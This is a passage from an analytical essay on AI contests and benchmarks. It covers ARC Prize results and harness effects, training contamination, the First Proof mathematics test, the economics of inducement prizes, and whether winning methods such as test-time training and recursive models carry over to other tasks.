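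The choice of problems made the result harder to interpret. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* uses difficulty ratings going back to 2000. Five of the 2025 problems were easy to medium, which had happened only once before in that period, and the sixth was one of the three hardest. A system could therefore score 35 with any level of ability from medium to just below the highest. Epoch AI concluded that the models had mainly become more reliable, and that the contest could not show whether they had gained new abilities.

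The official graders gave NVIDIA's open Nemotron system its 30 points a year later, but the five-point difference is weak evidence about the gap between open and closed systems because the two years had different problems.

### ARC scores from o3 to GPT-6.2

ARC Prize has tested frontier models alongside its contest since 2024. That December, François Chollet announced that o3 had scored 75.7% on the semi-private puzzles within a $10,000 limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing (quoted in Willison, 2024). At a later estimate of about $200 a task, even the cheaper run would have cost $20,000 for the 100 puzzles, twice the limit.

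o3's higher score passed the 85% threshold for the grand prize, but the model was closed and far too expensive to qualify. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) promised to keep the contest going until someone produced an efficient, open-source solution that scored 85%. Four teams did so almost two years later, on the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was the best commercial model on those puzzles in 2025, scoring 37.6% at $2.20 a task. A harness from the company Poetiq raised Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 31% to 54%, but at about 38 times the cost per task. For 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* lists 95.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 94.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 93.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

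| Year and puzzles | Best contest entry, private set | Frontier system, semi-private set | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, ARC-AGI-1 | 55.5% | o3, cheaper run: 75.7% | 20 |
| 2024, ARC-AGI-1 | 55.5% | o3, costlier run: 87.5% | 32 |
| 2025, ARC-AGI-2 | 24.0% | Claude Opus 4.5: 37.6% | 14 |
| 2025, ARC-AGI-2 | 24.0% | Gemini 3 Pro in Poetiq's harness: 54% | 30 |
| 2026, ARC-AGI-2 | 91.25% | GPT-6.2: 95.8% | 5 |

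The gap between the contest winner and the best frontier system fell from 30 points to 5 in a year. Some of that drop was unavoidable, because two scores close to 100% cannot be far apart. The contest winner's failure rate was 1.7 times that of the best frontier system in 2025 and about twice that in 2026. By that measure the contestants did not catch up, although the 2026 ratio depends on only about 15 failed puzzles in total.

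The delay between similar scores is a better guide. GPT-5.6 appears in ARC Prize's results on 9 July 2026 with 92.5%, slightly above the winning contest score. Contest entries closed on 2 November, so an offline program on a small budget nearly matched a frontier model from about four months earlier.

Open-weight models alone probably do not explain this. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B scored only 42.4% in August. If the leading entrants used models of about that size, as Tufa Labs did in the ARC-AGI-3 contest, their own training and software must have added a great deal.

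### Different puzzles behind the percentages

Contest winners and commercial models get their official scores on different puzzles, so the difference between their scores is only a rough estimate of the gap. Each ARC-AGI-2 set has 120 tasks, so the 4.6-point difference between 91.25% and 95.8% has a standard error of about 3.2 points and could be chance. The 30-point gap of 2025 is five times its standard error, which is too large to be chance.

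The sets can also differ in difficulty. Before it accepts an outside system's score, ARC Prize checks that the public and semi-private results are reasonably close, and the difference it allows depends on the version:

| Version | Public tasks compared with semi-private ones | Largest accepted difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Easier | 10 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | About the same | 3 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Harder | 15 |

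OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on the public ARC-AGI-3 games (13.3%) than on the semi-private ones (7.8%), although the public games are supposed to be harder. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares a public score of 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol with a semi-private score of 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, so GPT-5.6 Sol's eight-point lead may not be real.

Kaggle's public leaderboard uses the same semi-private puzzles as the tests of commercial models, so a fairer comparison is already possible. On these puzzles, the contest network with 76 million parameters scored 35.69%, while Qwen3.8-27B, which has about 355 times as many parameters, scored 42.4%. The comparison still somewhat favours the contest entry, because its developers could keep improving it in response to leaderboard scores.

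### Models that had practised

Developers have also trained frontier models on ARC puzzles, which makes the models' scores weaker evidence that they can handle something new. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the tested version of o3 on 75% of the public training set. The rules allow this, since the set exists for training. But when ARC Prize announced the scores, nobody had tested a version of o3 without that training.

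In 2025 ARC Prize found a less obvious sign that a model had been trained on its puzzles. Its test presents each grid as digits and mentions neither ARC nor colours. Yet in its reasoning, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC uses for those digits. The model was unlikely to guess these colours, so it had probably seen many ARC puzzles before.

This does not show that the model had seen the hidden puzzles. ARC Prize thinks a model can do well on a private set without memorising it, if the private puzzles closely resemble public ones it has trained on. It believed this was raising scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, but could not tell by how much or whether the companies had intended it. Contestants had also practised, as NVIDIA's team did on synthetic puzzles, so practice does not clearly favour the companies or the contestants.

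### One model, two ARC-AGI-3 scores

An ARC-AGI-3 game can take hundreds of moves, so a score depends heavily on what the harness lets the model retain. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, which puzzled OpenAI because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to two features of the official harness.

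First, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them. If it worked out on move 12 that yellow tiles open doors but didn't write this in a note, it might have to work it out again on move 13. Second, once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part.

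OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, in which the model summarises a long history and continues from the summary. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%. It argued that the new settings gave a fairer result because OpenAI trains its models to work this way and uses the same settings in its products.

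ARC Prize used a plain, uniform harness because it wants to measure the model's intelligence and exclude the ingenuity of people who write software for a particular test. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 used a hand-built harness. The model scored 97.1% on a game the harness was designed for and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

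That is strong evidence against harnesses built for particular games, but OpenAI's settings contain no information about any game. Chollet told critics that harnesses with knowledge of the benchmark were off limits, but that general settings available to every customer were acceptable if testers reported them and their cost. According to The Decoder, he acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when different companies' models run with different settings.

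In September 2026 ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra both ways. Its standard harness carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to keep. The "provider adapter" preserves the model's reasoning between moves and uses compaction. ARC Prize published results for several levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider adapter | Cost |
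|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

All eight runs cost more than the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's testing policy. Runs with more reasoning were cheaper because the model finished the games in fewer moves. More reasoning also raised the score by 24 points under the standard harness, but made almost no difference to the score with the adapter.

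Preserved reasoning may not be the main cause of the improvement. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter when reasoning effort was set to none. That run should have produced little private reasoning to preserve, so the adapter's handling of the game's history probably accounts for much of the gain. ARC Prize could check this by testing each feature separately.

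Many people, including TNW in its early coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Astra's score used the adapter and Sol's used the standard harness. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result. The table combines its scores with those in Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
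|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The adapter scores are better evidence of what these models can do, because the adapters use general features that any paying customer can turn on. The standard harness gives every model the same interface, but it also tests how well each model performs without its usual memory, and that ability varies widely. The three models' scores are 31 points apart under the standard harness and less than three points apart with adapters.

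The choice of harness also changes the comparison with the contest. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, slightly above GPT-6.2 Astra's standard score. But Tufa Labs could design its software for these games, so the fairer comparison is with Astra's adapter score of 100%, which is about 27 points higher. A harness built for the benchmark can help a frontier model just as much. TNW reports that with a harness from NVIDIA, Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level.

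### First Proof and unpublished mathematics

The organizers of First Proof, a test of research mathematics, included closed models without giving up control of the test. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes ten problems that mathematicians supplied from their own research. Each had a proof of at most eight pages that had never appeared online.

The First Proof organisers tested four systems in late May and early June 2026. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and university teams built the other three as harnesses around publicly available models. The organisers ran all the code, but the programs could call commercial models over the internet. Each system had 24 hours for the ten problems and no limit on how much text its models could generate. The university teams had to let First Proof publish their code, but no company had to release a model.

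About 30 mathematicians refereed the solutions without knowing which system had written them. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a proof that was correct or needed only minor repairs. On two others the best attempt needed major revision, and on the tenth, in metric geometry, no system made substantial progress. One system solved a problem about random processes with a new approach that impressed the referees. The total of seven combines results from four systems, so it may overstate what any one of them could do.

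The selection of problems put the AI systems at a disadvantage, because the contributors had first tried the candidate problems on several strong models for up to 30 minutes each, and those models solved none of the final ten. The systems did best on problems that resembled published work. Three of them solved a geometry problem by adapting a proof of a similar result from a paper by the problem's author, and several solutions copied wording from the paper without citing it.

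Referees also found that solutions often explained the routine steps in great detail but treated the hardest one too briefly. A contest that checks only final answers would miss this fault. But two or three experts refereed each of the 39 solutions, which would be impossible for the thousands of entries in a Kaggle contest.

The results were soon out of date as a measure of the best systems. By the end of July, OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks. By December, Faisal could add a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced with Anthropic's Claude.

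## Prize money, thresholds and unclaimed prizes

There are three main ways to pay for research. A grant goes to researchers the sponsor has chosen, who keep the money whether or not they succeed. A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly, so customers pay for the research. An inducement prize goes to whoever achieves a stated result. Economists tend to favour a prize when the sponsor can describe and check the result but doesn't know who can achieve it.

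In 1714, the British government offered £20,000 for a way to measure longitude at sea. A voyage could test any proposal, and few officials would have thought to give a grant to John Harrison, the clockmaker who solved the problem. But *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) recounts that Harrison found his solution in the 1750s and had to wait until 1773 for part of the money, after a bitter dispute over the conditions. AI contests avoid most such disputes because a program scores the entries under published rules.

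### What the sponsor needs to know

Wright (1983), in *The Economics of Invention Incentives*, compared patents, prizes and research contracts. According to a later summary, *Prizes vs Patents*, Wright found that the best method depends on what the sponsor knows. A sponsor that knows roughly what a result is worth can offer a suitable sum. If only the inventors know, a patent has an advantage, because the inventor's reward depends on what customers will pay.

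The usual argument against patents is that they keep prices high. Suppose a program costs $1 to run and its owner charges $10. Someone who values it at $6 goes without, although supplying it would have created $5 of benefit. A sponsor can avoid this loss by paying a prize and making the program free to copy. In Shavell and van Ypersele's (2001) model, letting inventors choose between a reward and intellectual property rights works better than offering property rights alone. Spulber (2014) disagrees in *Prices versus Prizes*, arguing that government prizes would remove the information that market prices give inventors to guide their work.

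AI prizes don't replace the market, because a company can ignore them and sell access to its model. The history of the Royal Society of Arts suggests that companies with commercially valuable models will often do so. *Prestige and Profit*, a study of several thousand of the society's awards between 1750 and 1850, found that inventors of commercially valuable items usually took out patents and bypassed the prizes. The society at first refused to reward patented inventions, much as ARC Prize refuses to pay for closed code. A prize with this condition attracts people who gain more from publishing their work than from selling it.

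### How much a prize should make teams spend

In the standard economic model of a contest, n equally able teams compete for one prize, V. Each team decides how much to spend, and its chance of winning is its share of everyone's spending. If a team spends x and its rivals spend S in total, its expected profit is

Vx/(x + S) − x

The team keeps spending until another dollar would add only a dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when

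VS/(x + S)² = 1

Because the teams are identical, each rival also spends x, so S = (n − 1)x. Substituting this gives

x = V(n − 1)/n²

In an early version of its 2026 rules, ARC Prize offered $425,000 for the top score. The table shows the model's predictions for a prize of that size.

| Teams | Spending per team | Total spending | Expected profit per team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $106,250 | $212,500 | $106,250 |
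| 10 | $38,250 | $382,500 | $4,250 |
| 100 | $4,208 | $420,750 | $43 |
| 1,000 | $425 | $424,575 | $0.43 |

When more teams enter, each team does less work. The total still rises, but never to more than the prize is worth. With a thousand teams, the sponsor gets a thousand small efforts, most of which probably repeat one another.

The prediction is far too low for winning teams. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) counts 5,169 individuals and teams that submitted entries for the Netflix Prize. Dividing the $1 million prize among them gives predicted spending of about $193 each, but the winners of the first progress prize put in more than 2,000 hours.

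One reason is that teams differ in skill. A strong team knows its chance is far better than one in 5,169, and many of the other teams submit an entry or two and give up. If only ten teams are serious contenders, the model's figure for ten is the relevant one. The model also leaves out every reward except the prize. A good result can lead to a job or attract investors, and some people enjoy competing.

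### Evidence from programming contests

Boudreau and colleagues tested the effect of extra rivals with data from TopCoder, a company that runs programming contests. Entrants had 75 minutes to solve three problems, and software scored their solutions. TopCoder divided each contest's entrants into "rooms" of up to 20, gave every room the same problems and ranked people within their own room. Room sizes varied for accidental reasons, such as people registering and then not turning up, so the researchers could compare rooms of different sizes working on the same problem, after adjusting for entrants' past ratings. They had 9,661 observations, covering 645 problems from 2001 to 2007.

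The average score in a room was typically 283, and each additional competitor lowered it by about five points. Going from 15 to 20 competitors would therefore lower it by about 9%. The standard model predicts that the same increase would reduce spending by 24%, though a score doesn't measure effort directly.

Adding competitors to a room lowered the best score less than the other scores, because each extra person might also have a good idea. Suppose each of ten teams has a 5% chance of finding the right approach. The chance that at least one succeeds is 40%. With 50 teams, rivalry might discourage them enough to cut each one's chance to 3%, but the chance that at least one succeeds would still rise to 78%.

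Boudreau and colleagues found that this benefit outweighed the discouragement only on uncertain problems. They treated a problem as more uncertain if it combined more areas of knowledge. A problem about overlapping playing cards needed one standard piece of mathematics, and 82% of the 264 submissions were correct. A basketball problem combined geometry, graph theory and probability, and only 47 of the 338 people who opened it solved it. Extra competitors improve the best result on problems like the basketball one, which is a good reason to open a contest like ARC Prize to everyone. A sponsor that wants a routine prediction system might do better with fewer competitors.

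The study's design is unusually strong, but 99% of its rooms had between 15 and 20 people and nobody worked longer than 75 minutes. It can't show what happens when a months-long contest grows from 1,500 teams to 8,000.

The effect of extra rivals also depends on an entrant's skill. According to the Innovation Growth Lab's summary of a later study of such tournaments by Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015), added competition hardly changed the performance of the weakest entrants. It increasingly discouraged entrants as their skill rose, but had a more positive effect near the very top. This fits the Netflix case, where the leading teams kept working however many others had signed up.

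Money may not have been the main attraction at TopCoder. Only about a third of its contests had cash prizes, and the company's executives saw little difference in performance between those and the rest, though this was an impression rather than an experimental result. Employers such as Google and Microsoft also used the ratings in hiring, so a good result had value even without a cash prize.

### Evidence from farm machinery

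Brunt and colleagues studied competitions in which the Royal Agricultural Society of England offered money and medals for better farm machines from 1839 to 1939. The society's engineers tested the entries, often on working farms. The researchers compared 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards with British patents of the same period.

Prizes attracted more entries and coincided with more patents in the same type of machinery. But a sponsor may offer prizes in fields that are already advancing, which would produce the same pattern. To rule this out, Brunt and colleagues looked at the years from 1856 to 1872, when the society rotated its prizes through three groups of machines on a fixed schedule. That schedule is very unlikely to have matched when inventions in each group would have come anyway. The estimated effects of cash prizes and gold medals were even larger in those years.

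Medals had more effect than money. The average cash prize covered only about a third of the sale price of one winning machine, let alone the cost of developing it, but a medal let manufacturers advertise the society's approval. Kaggle's medals and rankings work in much the same way.

Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2012) say that part of the increase in patents came from inventors moving from one kind of machine to another to follow the prizes. The 2011 working paper version had concluded that such switching could not explain the increase. Some of what a prize appears to create may therefore come at the expense of other work, and this seems likely in AI too. ARC Prize counted it as a success that start-ups had changed their plans to work on its puzzles, but those start-ups would presumably have worked on something else otherwise.

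### The marks that sponsors set

The table compares the main contests. A "mark" is the fixed result that a team must reach to win the sum in the third column.

| Contest | Mark | Sum for reaching it | Other prizes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix Prize | 10% lower error | $1 million | $50,000 a year for progress | Won in 2009 |
| Hutter Prize | None, but each award requires a 1% gain | In proportion to the gain | None | Eight awards, €37,895 in total |
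| Deepfake Detection Challenge, 2020 | None | Not applicable | $1 million for the top entries | Paid by rank |
| AIMO, first round, 2024 | 47 out of 50, on both leaderboards | About $794,000 | $253,952 for the top five | Unclaimed, best score 29 |
| AIMO, third round, 2026 | 47 out of 50 | $1,589,248 | About $270,000 for first place | Unclaimed, 46 on the leaderboard in April |
| AIMO grand prize | Gold medal at an approved olympiad | $5 million | The progress rounds | No award listed by July 2026 |
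| K Prize, first round, 2025 | 90% | $1 million | At least $50,000 for the top entry | Unclaimed, best score 7.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2, 2025 | 85% | $700,000 | $50,000 for top scores | Unclaimed, best score 24.03% |
| ARC-AGI-2, 2026 | 85% | $150,000 | $275,000 for the top eight | Four teams passed |
| ARC-AGI-3, 2026 | 100% | $700,000 | $75,000 for top scores, $75,000 for milestones | Unclaimed, best score 72.56% |
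| AIMO Interpretability Challenge, 2026 | None | Not applicable | $500 a track, planned | Results due on 11 December |

A sponsor has to set the winning threshold before anyone knows what is possible. If the threshold is too low, the sponsor pays for something that would have happened anyway, and if it is too high, teams ignore the prize. A team that must do $20,000 of work to compete for a $150,000 prize needs more than about a 13% chance of winning to expect a profit. For a $700,000 prize, it needs only about 3%.

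A large prize for a score that teams are unlikely to reach can matter less to them than a small prize that somebody is sure to win. In the ARC-AGI-3 contest, ARC Prize guaranteed $40,000 for first place and offered a $700,000 grand prize for a perfect score. For a team with a 20% chance of coming first and a 1% chance of a perfect score, first place was worth $8,000 on average and the grand prize $7,000.

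Chance also affects which entries reach a fixed threshold. On 120 puzzles, 85% means 102 correct answers. A system that solves 82% of such puzzles in the long run has a bit more than a one in five chance of reaching that score, and one that solves 88% has about a one in eight chance of missing it. AIMO's 2024 rule was much stricter than it looks, because an entry had to score at least 47 out of 50 on two sets of problems. A system with a long-run success rate of 90% would do that about 25% of the time on one set, but only about 6% of the time on both. Even a system that solved 95% would fail about 40% of the time.

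The Hutter Prize pays in proportion to each improvement instead of setting an all-or-nothing threshold. In a contest with 50 problems, the same rule would mostly reward chance differences in score.

Sponsors must also decide how much of the money goes to the winner. ARC Prize's early rules for 2026 gave first place 85% of the $500,000 for top scores. The later rules set aside $275,000 for scores, and ARC Prize gave first place 27% of it and divided the rest among seven other teams. According to the theory that Boudreau and colleagues review, a single prize works well when contestants are equally able and don't mind risk, and several prizes work better when contestants differ in ability and dislike risk. Kaggle's entrants, who range from students to NVIDIA's researchers, look much more like the second group.

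### Unpaid money and payments along the way

An unclaimed prize costs the sponsor little. In 2025 ARC Prize advertised more than $1 million, including the $700,000 grand prize, but the awards that Chollet and colleagues list for scores and papers total $137,500. For that sum, the organisers received 15,154 entries and 90 papers. If a sponsor kept the unawarded money every year, teams might begin to doubt that it meant to pay.

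Rolling the money over helps with this problem and makes the prize larger as the task becomes more feasible. The sum for a score of 47 in AIMO's contest doubled between 2024 and 2026. In principle, a growing prize could tempt a team to hold back a winning system. If the team expects the prize to double next year, waiting is worthwhile if it has a better than even chance of still being first. Four teams scored above 85% on ARC-AGI-2 in the same year, so waiting would have been too risky.

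A rollover also delays the publication of useful work, because teams have a reason to keep their methods secret until somebody wins. ARC Prize tried to prevent this in its ARC-AGI-3 contest by paying a total of $37,500 for published code at each milestone, then inviting everyone else to copy the winners' work.

Whether a leading team should accept such an offer depends on how much it expects to lose by publishing. Suppose it has a 50% chance of winning the $40,000 first prize if it keeps its code secret and a 30% chance if it publishes. Publishing costs it $8,000 on average and can earn it $25,000. But if the team were close to a perfect score, the same 20-point drop in its chance of winning the $700,000 grand prize would cost it $140,000. Milestone payments therefore work best while the grand prize looks out of reach. In at least one case, publishing early did not prevent a win: Tufa Labs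 took the June payment and still finished first in the final ranking.

### What an unclaimed prize shows

An unclaimed prize shows only that no eligible entrant met the threshold under the contest's rules by the deadline, but people often conclude much more. When the 2025 ARC Prize contest ended without a winner, Chollet and colleagues put the words "New ideas still needed" at the top of the results page. The next year's developments on ARC-AGI-2 are a good test of the stronger conclusions.

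One possible reason for an unclaimed prize is that no AI system could do the task. At the end of 2025, none had officially reached 85% on ARC-AGI-2, but the contest's best score of 24% greatly understated what AI could do. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports that by Christmas, seven weeks after entries closed, Poetiq had reached 75% on the public puzzles with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. That cost just under $8 a puzzle, about 40 times as much as the winning entry, and the public puzzles were easier to prepare for. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 passed 85% on the semi-private set while the prize was still unclaimed, as o3 had done with the first version of the puzzles.

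Teams can pass a prize threshold within a year of a contest in which nobody came close. The best score in the 2025 contest, which closed on 3 November, was 24%. This was evidence that nobody was about to win, but poor evidence about the following year. The next contest closed 364 days later with four teams above the threshold.

Four teams reached 85% after ARC Prize had cut the reward for doing so from $700,000 to $150,000. This clearly rules out a third explanation, that the reward for reaching 85% had been too small. Money may still have mattered, because the teams could also win other prizes.

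The conclusion that new ideas were needed is harder to judge. If the rise came mainly from better open-weight models, the judgment depends on whether their developers used new ideas to improve them.

How much an unclaimed prize should change someone's mind depends on who could have won it. Let h be the probability, before the contest, that some AI system can do the task, and e the chance that such a system would enter and pass if it existed. If nobody wins, the probability that such a system exists falls to

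h(1 − e)/(1 − he)

How much an unclaimed prize shows about whether a capable system exists depends on how likely such a system would have been to win. Suppose the probability that one exists is initially 50%. If it would have had a 90% chance of winning, the prize going unclaimed lowers that probability to 9%, but if it would have had only a 10% chance, the probability falls only to 47%. In the 2025 ARC Prize, 1,455 teams were looking for an open program that could solve the puzzles for about 20 cents each, so their failure was strong evidence that nobody yet knew how to build one. The rules excluded closed commercial models, so the unclaimed prize was no evidence about what those models could do.

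A prize can also be unclaimed because the sponsor has not yet decided whether a result qualifies, as with NVIDIA's olympiad score and AIMO's $5 million prize.

An unclaimed prize may be close to being won, or it may never be won. In 1877 the Royal Agricultural Society's judges withheld a gold medal for a machine that could bind sheaves of corn because none of the entries worked well enough, but a year later they awarded it to an improved version of one of them. In 1852 the society had offered £1,000 for a cheap fertiliser as good as Peruvian guano, and Nesta, a British innovation foundation, lists no winner. Scores can often distinguish the two cases. The best-known score in AIMO's third round was one problem short of the threshold, while the K Prize winner was more than 80 percentage points short.

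## Whether winning methods advance research

A contest can be worth running even if nobody wins the prize, because entrants may develop methods that are useful elsewhere. A contest should get credit for advancing research only if a method works on other tasks, people outside the contest have adopted it, and the contest contributed something to it, such as data, money, publicity or a fair comparison with other methods. Without the last condition, a sponsor could claim credit for any good method that an entrant happened to use.

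### ImageNet, Higgs and CASP

The best-known success is AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto that won the ImageNet challenge in 2012. Entrants had five guesses at the main object in a photograph, from 1,000 categories. AlexNet had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Its developers, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, achieved this by averaging seven networks, but a single network reached 18.2% on the validation images, which accounts for nearly three quarters of the lead. Within two years, most leading entrants used the same kind of network, and other researchers had adapted it to find and outline objects in more complicated scenes.

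AlexNet is a convolutional network, a type that dates from the 1980s, long before the ImageNet contest. A Swiss team had already won a traffic-sign contest with one in 2011. ImageNet contributed 1.2 million labelled photographs, enough to train a network with 60 million parameters, and a hidden test that made the size of AlexNet's improvement hard to dispute.

In 2014 physicists from the ATLAS experiment at CERN ran a Kaggle contest on distinguishing simulated Higgs boson decays from similar events. Gábor Melis won with an ensemble of neural networks, but people mostly remember the contest for gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees and fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. Many entrants used XGBoost, a fast version written by Tianqi Chen, and Chen and Tong He received a special award for their software.

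XGBoost then spread quickly. Chen and Guestrin found that 17 of 29 winning Kaggle solutions published in 2015 used it. In 2022 Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux found that tree-based methods, including XGBoost, still beat neural networks on medium-sized tables of data from many fields. The Higgs contest helped make XGBoost popular, but Jerome Friedman had already described its underlying method, gradient boosting, by 2001.

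CASP, a biennial assessment of protein-structure prediction that began in 1994, has the strongest claim of the three to have advanced research. Entrants predict protein shapes that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median accuracy score of 92.4 out of 100, which is close to the accuracy of laboratory experiments. Before DeepMind published its full method, researchers at the University of Washington used ideas from its CASP presentation to build a rival system, RoseTTAFold. DeepMind also adapted AlphaFold to predict how several proteins fit together.

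CASP's influence started earlier. The first AlphaFold, in 2018, built on the work of previous entrants, who had used neural networks to predict which parts of a protein touch. But AlphaFold also depended on DeepMind's money and on decades of experimental structures in a public database.

ImageNet and CASP offered no large cash prize, and the Higgs contest paid only $13,000 in total. A contest can evidently influence research without much money, though these cases don't show whether a larger prize would have helped.

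### Ensembles and tricks for one dataset

Very large ensembles rarely meet the first two conditions. The winners of the Netflix Prize fitted theirs to one collection of ratings, and even Netflix did not use the whole ensemble. Part of an ensemble can still be influential, as matrix factorisation was.

Tricks that depend on one dataset usually fail on others. Patient ID numbers predicted cancer in KDD Cup 2008 only because of how the organisers had combined the records. Reordering Wikipedia's articles helped win the Hutter Prize, but a general-purpose compressor won't always be given a collection of related articles.

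Entrants can check whether their method generalizes by trying it on a different kind of problem. Case and Danger built a second version of their symbolic puzzle solver, AlexNot, that recovers differential equations from sparse, noisy measurements in physics, the life sciences and business. This is some evidence that the approach is general, although it comes from the developers.

### Test-time training beyond ARC

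Test-time training, the method behind the top ARC scores of 2024 and 2025, meets the first two conditions. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues tried it in 2024 on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of language and logic tasks. Given ten worked examples of each task, a language model scored 50.5% with the examples only in its prompt and 57.8% when it was also trained on them. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used a related method at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, training on variations of the contest problems while it searched for proofs.

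Test-time training came only partly from work on ARC. Yu Sun and colleagues had proposed it for image recognition by 2020, and data compressors in the PAQ family have long adjusted their weights while reading a file. ARC Prize probably helped most by showing how much language models could gain from the method. For example, Akyürek and colleagues used ARC as a main test of their version.

### Taking apart the Hierarchical Reasoning Model

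The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which appeared in 2025, shows why a high score may not reveal which part of a system is worth copying. HRM has 27 million parameters and scored about 40% on ARC-AGI-1. Its two networks update at different rates, which its developers compared to the way the brain works at different speeds.

ARC Prize investigated HRM's score with an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to see which ones matter, and published the results in August 2025 as *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) summarises the main findings in *Less is More*. Training the model to improve its answer over several rounds, with a correction after each, raised accuracy from 19% to 39%. The two-speed hierarchy that gave HRM its name raised accuracy only from 35.7% to 39.0% compared with an ordinary network, a difference of about 13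 puzzles in 400.

This result applied to the hierarchy as trained in HRM. Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) kept the repeated updates but used one network instead of two, and learned from a full cycle of updates instead of only the last steps. Learning from the full cycle raised accuracy on a set of very hard sudokus from 56.5% to 87.4%. Repeated updating within each round could therefore matter a great deal, even though the biological hierarchy did not.

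Later work supports this distinction. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled comparison between a model with separate fast and slow networks and one with a single shared network and the same total number of parameters. Neither was consistently better. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) likewise cites analyses that attribute HRM's results mostly to repeated computation.

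ARC Prize did not invent HRM, but its ablation was useful because it kept other researchers from copying a part of the model that did little for its performance.

### The Tiny Recursive Model on other tasks

Shakhvalieva and colleagues compared TRM with HRM, their own recursive model and an ordinary network without recursion on several kinds of puzzle. In one, the Game of Life, the cells of a grid switch on and off by a fixed rule, and the model must predict the grid after a given number of steps. In another, the model must fill in the missing operators in an arithmetic calculation.

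| Task | Ordinary network | HRM | TRM | Shakhvalieva and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard sudokus | 18.3% | 50.0% | 87.4% | 98.4% |
| Mazes | 8.0% | 71.1% | 80.0% | 84.7% |
| Arithmetic, results outside the training range | 7.5% | 13.8% | 36.2% | 71.2% |
| Game of Life, outside the training conditions | 7.5% | 0.3% | 7.1% | 65.8% |
| ARC-AGI-1, two attempts | 33.5% | 40.3% | 44.6% | 59.5% |
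| ARC-AGI-2, two attempts | 1.7% | 4.2% | 2.5% | 11.7% |

TRM's advantage over the ordinary network was 69 points on sudokus and 72 on mazes, but only 11 on ARC-AGI-1, and it had no advantage on the Game of Life. The method therefore helps on some tasks outside the contest. But these tasks are narrow, with exact answers and short inputs, and success on them is weak evidence of ability in ordinary language or scientific work. The ARC-AGI-2 figures are especially uncertain, since TRM solved about six fewer of the 120 puzzles in this comparison than its published score of 8% implies.

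ARC may have been a poor test of what recursion adds. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) examined a version of TRM that ARC Prize had released so that others could check the result. It scored 38.25% after the first recursion step and 40.50% after the fourth. Much of its accuracy came from voting. It scored 29.25% with one attempt at each original puzzle, and voting over 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle raised this to 40.00%.

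That version also depended completely on a label identifying each puzzle. When Roye-Azar and colleagues replaced the labels with a blank or random one, accuracy fell to zero, although the grids were unchanged. TRM learns what to do with a label by training on the puzzle's demonstrations, so it can't answer a new puzzle without that training. Vakde matched TRM's score on ARC-AGI-1 with a small transformer trained from scratch, which is another reason to doubt recursion's role.

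On sudokus, by contrast, extra rounds help considerably. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) describes a variant whose accuracy rose from 85.1% with eight rounds to 91.2% with 16 and 96.7% with 64.

Their variant also removes TRM's division between working notes and a current answer. It keeps one list of numbers, s, and updates each number by

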